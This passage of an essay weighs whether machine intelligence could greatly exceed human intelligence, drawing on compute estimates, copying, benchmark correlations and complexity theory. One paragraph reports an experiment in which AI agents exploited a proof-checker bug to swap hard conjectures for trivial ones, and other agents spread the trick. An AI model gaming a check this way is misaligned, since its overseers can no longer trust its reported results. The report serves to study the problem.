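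None of these ratios is a ratio of thinking power, though. A transistor switching is much simpler than a neuron firing. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, consulted more than 30 experts on how much computation would match the brain, and judged that $10^{15}$ basic arithmetic operations a second was more likely than not to be enough. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about that many at low precision and draws up to 700 watts. A 200-megawatt data centre could power fewer than 300,000 of them, even if it used no power for cooling. By this estimate it would have the raw computing power of a few hundred thousand brains, a huge advantage but well short of ten million.

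The same figures make the brain about 35 times as energy-efficient as the chip. The online essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates that, given the brain's layout, its wiring sends signals with an energy efficiency within about a factor of ten of the best possible. Evolution may therefore have come close to the limit of what such wiring can do with 20 watts. Machines can use far more power, and the physical limits on computation are a long way off.

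Biology sets the brain's size and speed, and a machine need not share them. But this comparison doesn't show how much a mind improves with more computing power. A data centre running a bad algorithm would still be unintelligent. Legg's own prediction depends on researchers learning more about how to build intelligent systems, and he told Google DeepMind's interviewer that on some tasks computational complexity might leave a superintelligence not much better than people.

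### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals cannot.

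Someone who thinks human reasoning is near its limit can accept much of this. Chollet grants machines more speed and better memory, and Smith's argument relies on manufacturing them in large numbers. Both could accept a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person and did a year's thinking in under nine hours. They could also accept a billion copies of it without calling the result a collective superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's definition, which requires the group to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Even if someone could run a billion copies, they might not meet that definition.

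Such a sceptic has to reject quality superintelligence, and Bostrom's most concrete argument for it concerns eyesight. Seeing a room takes a massive amount of computation, yet it feels effortless while a geometry exercise feels hard, because we have dedicated machinery for vision. Nobody has anything comparable for engineering, programming or business strategy, so people do that work with slow general-purpose reasoning. A machine with dedicated machinery for programming might notice a flaw in a huge program as easily as we notice that a chair is missing a leg.

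This helps explain Towell's point that people are good at the problems they evolved to solve. It is more convincing for programming than for business strategy, where results are slow and noisy and there may be fewer regular patterns for any machinery to exploit.

Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind could do the research needed to design a better one. That assumes a better mind is possible, which believers in a nearby ceiling deny. Even if they are right, a fast mind of ordinary quality could be very hard to keep up with, because its overseers would have a few hours to check what had taken it a year to work out. Speed helps less when the mind has to wait for something. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a month-long laboratory experiment would seem to take more than eighty years.

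### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which increase as computers improve. A single system can take in and produce information faster than a person can, and models can already read several books in seconds. Such a system can also think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and hold far more in working memory.

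The remaining advantages exist because a program is separate from the computer that runs it. Engineers can move it to better hardware, perhaps without stopping it. They can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and pause or restore the copies. It takes about 25 years to raise and train a doctor, but engineers could duplicate a program trained in medicine in the time it takes to copy its files. Copies can also pool their experience. If they share a design, they can average the changes that training makes to each of their networks, so that every copy learns from the experience of all of them.

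An AI that learns from a record of another agent's decisions may draw the wrong lesson, because the record may leave out what that agent knew when it acted. Fast communication might also be a handicap. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that people form abstractions and deep models of the world because they can communicate so little of what is in their heads.

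The bottleneck is narrow. Zheng and Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses gather at least a billion. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 10 bits is about two words. Zheng and Meister regard the gap as unexplained, so it is hard to say whether the bottleneck helps us think or only slows us down. Models trained on human writing seem to learn many human abstractions, but they may be unable to form new ones.

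After weighing these advantages, Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI will level off near the human level, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones. Individual systems could still stall there. The judgment rests on general reasoning about hardware and copying, since nobody has yet measured how the intelligence of large groups of AI systems grows with their size.

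### How many copies could run

Even if individual systems stall at human level, there is still an argument for superintelligence based on the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. After five years of tenfold annual growth, a developer that started with a thousand copies of a system could run 100,000 times as many, or a hundred million.

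The result depends heavily on which trends continue after the stall. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, it would rise nearly a hundredfold, and investors may not fund that growth if AI has stopped getting smarter. Genewein and colleagues therefore also give a more cautious figure for readers who doubt that spending can keep rising, which is that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At the other extreme, they cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year.

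| What continues after the stall | Growth per year | Copies after five years, for each one at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware only | 1.5 times | About 8 |
| Cheaper hardware and rising spending | 3.75 times | About 740 |
| Cheaper hardware and better algorithms | 4 times | About 1,000 |
| All three | 10 times | 100,000 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate | 25 times | About 10 million |

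These figures are based on the assumption that the copies get a constant share of computing power and that each needs no more than before. Developers might instead spend the extra computing power on research or simulations. On the other hand, a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as a full-time employee. Even thousandfold growth in computing power would turn ten thousand artificial workers into ten million, so the total amount of artificial thinking could still grow well beyond its present level if individual ability stalled.

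### What coordination takes back

A hundred thousand workers rarely do a hundred thousand times as much as one. How much coordination costs depends first on whether the work divides. If the copies have 100,000 unrelated problems to solve, they can take one each and lose almost nothing. A single project usually has steps that must wait for earlier ones. If a fraction $s$ of the work has to be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among $N$ copies, the project goes faster by a factor of

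$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that must be done in sequence limits how much extra copies of an AI can speed it up. If that part is 5% of the work, 100,000 copies finish only about 20 times faster than one copy, and a million would be hardly any faster. If it is 1%, 100,000 copies finish about 100 times faster.

The copies also have to keep each other informed. A workforce of 100,000 contains about five billion pairs of workers, which is one reason human organisations have layers of managers who pass on summaries. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could be much flatter, since an AI chief executive might talk to every employee. Bostrom adds that copies with a common goal would avoid the conflicts of interest that make human groups inefficient.

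However, identical copies of a model are likely to share mistakes, so combining their answers helps less. Suppose 101 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 60% of the time, no more often than a single adviser. Human teams gain a lot from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far copies of one model can get the same benefit by starting from different instructions.

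Bad ideas can also spread quickly through such a group. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on problems they hadn't solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A large collective would have to devote some of its effort to checking its own work.

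Human science gives a rough idea of how large the losses could be. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists grew by about the same factor, so the total number of advances barely changed. He attributed the fall to how science is organised, because no scientist can read more than a small fraction of what the others write. Another commenter, who worked on graphene, thought the problems themselves had become harder. The first graphene experiments won a Nobel Prize and were simple enough for many laboratories to do, but within a few years a publishable result required stacking several materials, which was extremely difficult.

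The count probably exaggerates the decline, since people who compile lists of great discoveries may choose a similar number from every period, however much was discovered. But the two explanations have different implications for AI. If the cause is a shortage of attention, machines that read everything and share what they learn could solve much of the problem. If the easy discoveries have already been made, a million artificial scientists would face the same harder questions we do.

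Genewein and colleagues propose that a superintelligence must outdo tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time. Running many copies of a human-level system would probably not be enough to meet this standard, because the experts have already divided up the work that can be divided, and what remains is largely a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. To finish ten times sooner, the copies would also have to think faster. Genewein and colleagues expect more computing power to allow both more copies and faster ones, and find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence.

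## The case that there is no single scale

Arguments about how far machines can surpass human intelligence usually assume that intelligence is a single quantity that one mind can have more of than another. Some critics reject this assumption. They think we can sensibly ask whether a machine is better than people at chess or chemistry, but not whether it is more intelligent overall, or how close people are to the maximum.

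Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of WIRED, argued to a wide audience in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has found a measure that ranks parrots, dolphins and horses from least to most intelligent. Kelly thought of a mind as many abilities, each with its own limit. He expected machines to exceed us at many of them, but he did not expect any one machine to exceed us at everything, because a general design is usually worse at each job than a specialized one.

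### The No Free Lunch theorem

Kelly offered that trade-off as an engineer's maxim. Others, like Chollet, have looked for support in the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search methods in 1997. A similar result holds for learning. A small example shows why no method can beat another on average over all possible problems.

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, so there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the values at the first two points and must predict the third. A "copier" predicts that the third value will match the second, and a "contrarian" predicts that it will differ.

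| Values at the three points | Copier predicts | Contrarian predicts | Correct learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Copier |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Contrarian |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Copier |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Copier |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrarian |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Contrarian |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Copier |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, and no learner could do better. For any first two values, exactly two functions fit, one with a 0 at the third point and one with a 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

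The tie depends on counting all eight functions equally, a step Yudkowsky rejected in his reply to Chollet. If neighbouring points share a value 90% of the time, the copier is right 90% of the time and the contrarian 10%. Much of the world is like this, since today's weather resembles yesterday's and most objects stay where we left them. But functions without any pattern vastly outnumber the rest. With 100 points, programs shorter than 90 bits can generate fewer than one in a thousand of the possible functions. An equal average over all the functions is therefore mostly an average over noise, which nobody can predict or has much reason to predict. The Legg-Hutter score avoids this problem by giving simpler environments more weight.

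The theorem does show that a learner has to assume something about the world, and that an assumption can help in one place and hurt in another. But a learner may be able to cover several possibilities with very few extra mistakes. Suppose a long sequence either never changes or alternates forever between two symbols. The copier is perfect on the constant sequence and always wrong on the alternating one. A learner that starts as a copier, then switches to predicting the opposite of the last symbol after its first mistake, makes no mistakes on the constant sequence and only one on the alternating one. It would still fail on other patterns, but on these two it makes at most one more mistake than a specialist would.

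### Whether people are general

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies that even people have general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that our apparent generality is an illusion. As an example, he said that "we suck" at chess because we cannot hold enough possible lines of play in memory.

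Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis calls an architecture general if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the human brain comes close. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he was more impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

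LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that people are neither universal nor general. In their view, our finite memory, time and attention limit us to a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that play far better are no longer hard to write.

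The size of the sliver of problems humans can solve is a weak argument, because most of what lies outside it is noise. Hassabis's appeal to what a brain could learn with unlimited time is no stronger, because it shows little about what a brain can learn in the time it has. Deutsch's appeal to universal computers had the same flaw, since it showed little about how soon anyone would find a good idea. Chess is better evidence that human ability has gaps even among problems with plenty of structure. It is orderly and learnable, and people have studied it for centuries, but they are still much worse at it than a laptop.

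Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They expect the best results from specialists like AlphaFold, and think a system that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry would probably lose to a specialist at each. One reason they give is that training one network on conflicting tasks can make it worse at some of them. They also argue that a system with finite energy that tried to learn infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each.

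That last argument works only if the tasks have little in common. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives a counterexample in its post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. When language models were first becoming popular, training them only to predict the next word of web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that one system might match the specialists by sending each problem to the right specialised part of itself. Such a system could be superhuman at a very wide range of things, and it would matter little whether we called it one mind or several. Their proposal is therefore an argument about how to build very capable AI, and it doesn't imply a low ceiling on what AI can do.

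### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single scale. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but deny that there is any definitive list of goals and environments or any correct set of weights. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula could give a very different result.

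Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, while system B scores 60 and 70. A is more intelligent if mathematics counts for more than half of the total, and B is if it counts for less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the choice of weights is arbitrary. But a system that scored 95 and 80 would beat both A and B whatever the weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires this kind of comparison, because a machine must greatly exceed people in virtually all domains to meet it. So it can make sense to call a machine superintelligent even if no single number measures intelligence.

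Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a machine unlikely. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, and sometimes brilliant insight with absurd mistakes in the same area. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways no person would notice. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers fooled in this way were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People have comparable weaknesses, such as susceptibility to optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that people are unintelligent.

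A single ridiculous failure and a high IQ score are both poor evidence of whether a system has general ability. In people, doing well on IQ tests may go along with other abilities, but there is no guarantee that the same abilities go together in a machine.

### How far AI abilities rise together

Researchers can check which abilities go together by comparing models' scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. The scores are strongly related. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both put the models in exactly the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

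Another method is to replace each model's list of scores with a single number, chosen to reproduce as much of the variation between models as possible. Psychologists have done this with human test results since 1904, and one number typically captures 40–60% of the variation. For AI it often captures more. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) found that one number captured 79% of the variation across twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or office tasks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected the scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. Five of a model's scores were enough to predict its others with a median error of about four percentage points.

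These results count against the idea that AI abilities are largely independent, but they have two possible explanations. There might be one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or there might be many separate abilities, and developers might pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But a ceiling on one underlying ability would stop progress everywhere at about the same time, while separate abilities could each level off at a different point.

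Some of the correlation arises because newer models are better at most things. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one number accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. After removing the trend over time, the figure was 77%, which is still a strong common factor. The paper also found that this factor weakened as developers began training models to reason at length. On a set of four benchmarks, one number accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group has just four models, so the decline might be due to chance.

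After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern in the remaining variation. Some models were unusually good at long computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five that fit this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this does not seem to have made its models exceptional at mathematics. This is mild evidence that developers have to improve at least some abilities separately.

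A single scale works worst when it covers people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so one number can't rank them correctly on both. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore estimates four separate abilities for each model and for each of nine groups of people. In August 2026 the best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge but behind human experts at abstract puzzles. These estimates are rough, because only 6% of the possible scores were available. If the trend continued, models would overtake the best human group at the puzzles by mid-2028, so the unevenness could be temporary.

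### Failures on easy questions

Even with a common factor, models can improve at everything together and still be far better than people at some things and far worse at others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for these odd weaknesses with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

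The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. Some drop is unavoidable, since a system that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The test also exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, because it was built from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong.

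Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of visual perception, has similar results. Models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall scores rose, and all the models failed the same 62% of the counting questions. Yet the recent achievements that Kelly and colleagues list include formally verified progress that mathematicians made with AI on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A technology that can help with such mathematics but can't reliably count objects in a picture doesn't match any familiar human level.

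### Judging danger from an uneven profile

The critics' strongest point about ceilings is that each ability can have its own. A system might stop improving at counting objects in pictures while it continues to improve at mathematics. But separate ceilings do not have to be low, and a system can make up for a weakness by using another program, as a language model does when it runs a calculator.

Whether an AI is dangerous depends less on its overall level of ability than on whether it has the abilities a particular harm requires. Epoch AI cautions that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. In the Policy Lab's data, the best model scored 81% on a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, compared with 43% for human experts. On a similar biology test, it scored 88%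 and the experts 61%. These tests mostly measure breadth of recall, and a model that does well on them may be unable to carry out an experiment, though a person with laboratory training could supply that skill.

Unreliable models can also be dangerous. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* scored 100% when they needed only one success in several attempts. A hospital needs its system to be right every time, but someone trying to break into a computer network can often keep trying until something works. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 99%.

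Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard. An AI could become dangerous in one area while still making mistakes that no child would make, and observers waiting for those mistakes to stop would react too late.

Safety does not seem to lie on a single scale either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models and found that eight safety benchmarks measured three different things. How strictly a model refused requests had almost no relation to its score on the factor that includes truthfulness, so a developer who has tested a model's refusals still has to test its truthfulness.

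## What computational complexity and physics rule out

Some limits come from mathematics or physics, so they apply to every machine and every person, whatever their mix of strengths and weaknesses. The best-known argument for such limits comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. If some problems are too hard for any computer, they should also be too hard for any mind, however intelligent.

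### Easy problems and hard ones

Suppose a committee must accept or reject each of $n$ proposals. Each member submits three wishes, such as "accept A, reject C, accept F", and is satisfied if the committee grants at least one. Determining whether some combination of decisions would satisfy every member is a problem called 3-SAT. With two options per proposal, there are $2^n$ combinations to check, about a thousand for ten proposals and a million billion for fifty.

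Complexity theorists sort problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Putting a list in alphabetical order is in P. The class NP contains the problems for which we can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if we can't find one. 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, each involving up to three variables, is in NP because we can check a proposed choice against each condition in turn. It is also "NP-complete", which means that a fast algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, and therefore that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

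PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much more. A typical problem is whether one player can force a win in a game of limited length. A list of White's moves isn't enough to show that White can force a win, because White needs an answer to every reply Black might make, at every turn. PSPACE also appears in the theory behind debate, one proposal for supervising AI.

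### Walsh's argument

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used these ideas to argue against the prospect of runaway machine intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argued that even exponential improvements in computers cannot overcome computational complexity.

For some problems, a much faster computer can handle only slightly larger cases. Suppose a committee must accept or reject each of 50 proposals, and a computer can check every combination of decisions in a day. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 70 proposals in the same time, because each extra proposal doubles the number of combinations and a million is about $2^{20}$. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the committee could consider one more proposal every two years. In other problems, the number of possibilities grows even faster. A computer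 that can try every order in which to do 20 jobs could manage only 24 jobs in the same time after a millionfold speed-up.

Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that their intelligence would then grow explosively. He conceded that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI often copes with hard problems through heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he thought heuristics had limits too, so that even a superhuman intelligence would be unable to solve some problems well.

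The arithmetic also assumes that the faster computer uses the same method. The best 3-SAT algorithms known by 2025 need about $1.31^n$ steps instead of $2^n$. In the time it takes to check every combination for 50 proposals, such an algorithm could handle about 128, ignoring overheads. The better method adds about 78 proposals, while the millionfold speed-up added 20. Walsh's argument works well against anyone who expects superintelligence to come from speed alone, but it is weaker against someone who thinks a more intelligent machine would find better methods.

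### Why hard problems may not hold a machine back

A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in most of the cases that come up. The Held–Karp algorithm for the travelling salesman problem would take far longer than the age of the universe to find the shortest route through a hundred cities. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Their program exploited regularities in the layout, and it is not guaranteed to finish quickly on points chosen to defeat it.

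Often an approximate answer will do. Suppose we want to divide a group of people between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are separated. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. But in the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible result. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that this implies that, for a wide range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard technique, which Goemans and Williamson used.

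That supports Walsh's claim that heuristics have limits. If P and NP are different, no machine can quickly guarantee 90% of the best possible score on every version of the two-room problem. But a perfect answer would be at most 14% better than what the standard method guarantees, so the machine loses little by falling short of it. The machine would also gain little over a person with the standard software, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect of many tasks. Other hard problems can't be approximated this well. For example, finding even a very rough approximation to the largest group of people who all know one another is NP-hard.

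A machine that competes with people also doesn't need to be perfect. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) points out that a machine can qualify as superintelligent without solving impossible problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a related argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity theory describes how the time and memory needed grow as problems get larger, but it ignores constant factors, which may decide who wins. If two firms bid for a delivery contract, the one that can plan routes 2% cheaper can win every time, even though neither has found the best routes.

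Chess programs are superhuman at a task that nobody can do perfectly. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an $n \times n$ board takes exponential time, and their proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about P and NP. The ordinary board has roughly $10^{44}$ legal positions, and nobody knows whether White can force a win. Yet a program on a laptop can beat any human player, because it only has to choose better moves than its opponent. By contrast, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy cites, solved draughts (checkers) in 2007. Perfect play leads to a draw, so no future machine can do better against a perfect opponent.

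### A signature scheme and a new idea

Worst-case hardness matters more when an opponent chooses the problem. Cryptographers protect messages with problems they believe are hard in nearly every case, so a machine can't rely on getting an easy one. These problems may still be easier than cryptographers believe.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

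Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, so halving the strength cuts the work needed to break the key by far more than half. An attacker needs about $2^{128}$ steps to break a 128-bit key but only $2^{64}$ to break a 64-bit one. Getting the same speedup from hardware would require a computer 18 billion billion times faster.

Yampolskiy wrote in an earlier paper that any progress on such hard problems would come from more hardware, not greater intelligence. The attack on HAWK is a counterexample. It did not contradict complexity theory, because nobody had proved that HAWK was secure. Experts' earlier failures to break HAWK were evidence of the limits of their ability as well as of the scheme's strength.

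### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables and $c$ is a fixed number above zero. An algorithm that takes $1.31^n$ steps corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.39. ETH allows faster algorithms than that, but rules out any whose exponent, as a share of $n$, keeps shrinking towards zero as $n$ grows.

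In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that one of its models had proved ETH false, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Both companies' algorithms solve 3-SAT in a time of

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The $O$ hides a constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so for any fixed $c$ it is less than $cn$ once $n$ is large enough.

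Genewein and colleagues call these results "candidate refutations", but the evidence is now firm. OpenAI supplied a version of its proof, with a slightly weaker bound, that the proof-checking program Lean had verified. Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that Lean had checked the right statement. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a separate, elementary proof of 18 pages, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass worked out the main ideas themselves and used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

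*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why the new algorithms are useless in practice. Anthropic's method spreads the formula over a network of nodes and then merges groups of nodes in rounds. Each further round divides the exponent by a constant, about 1.4 in one version, but squares the number of nodes required. Starting from two nodes, ten rounds would divide the exponent by 32 but require $2^{1024}$ nodes, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

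Majdoddin improved the method and calculated that it would beat older algorithms only on formulas with at least $2^{420}$ clauses (committee members) and as many variables (proposals) as clauses. For 3-SAT in general, it would need about $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ variables. He also proved that no algorithm of the same family could beat older algorithms in general below about $2^{6000}$ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. Szeider found that even its better version tries every combination unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

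The algorithms don't help with every hard problem. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best general algorithm still takes roughly $2^n$ steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives a subtler example. Suppose a city wants to watch every street with cameras at as few junctions as possible. This problem gains a faster algorithm in theory, but no such gain is known if the chosen junctions must also form a connected network, because the natural way to express that condition takes about $n \log n$ variables.

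*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of the hardness results researchers had derived from ETH hold almost unchanged under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis rules out only algorithms whose exponent grows like a smaller power of the input's length $L$, such as $L^{0.99}$, and the new algorithms don't come close to that. Where ETH ruled out algorithms that take much fewer than $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, the older hypothesis still rules out those that take $2^{n^{0.49}}$.

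The refutation of ETH hardly changes what machines can compute, but it is a reason to rely less on conjectured limits. Many specialists had built on ETH for 27 years, and it was false. Anyone who argues that a hard problem will stop a superintelligence should say whether the problem has been proven hard or whether people have only failed to solve it for a long time.

### New limits with proofs

AI has also helped prove that some limits are real. The determinant and the permanent are two numbers calculated from an $n \times n$ table. Both are sums of the same products, but in the determinant half of them have a minus sign, which allows shortcuts. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of additions and multiplications in any formula-like procedure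 for the permanent must grow faster than every fixed power of $n$. Computer scientists have long regarded this result, known as VP ≠ VNP, as a warm-up for proving that P and NP differ.

A second proof concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the work in a neural network. The schoolbook method needs about $n^3$ multiplications for two $n \times n$ tables, and since the late 1960s researchers had been finding methods whose work grows more slowly with $n$. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of the tables multiplies the work by eight with the schoolbook method, and by about 4.8 with the best possible one. No intelligence will find a method whose work grows more slowly than that, but a very intelligent system could still design a neural network that needs less matrix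 multiplication.

### Questions that no program can answer

Some problems cannot be solved even with unlimited time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a tester existed, we could write a program that ran the tester on the program's own code and then did the opposite of whatever the tester predicted. The tester would therefore be wrong about that program.

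Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in mathematics five years earlier. Any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people escape this limit because we can see that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true. But the sentence is true only if the axioms are consistent, and people have no infallible way to know that their own reasoning is consistent. So there is little reason to think that Gödel's limit applies to machines but not to people.

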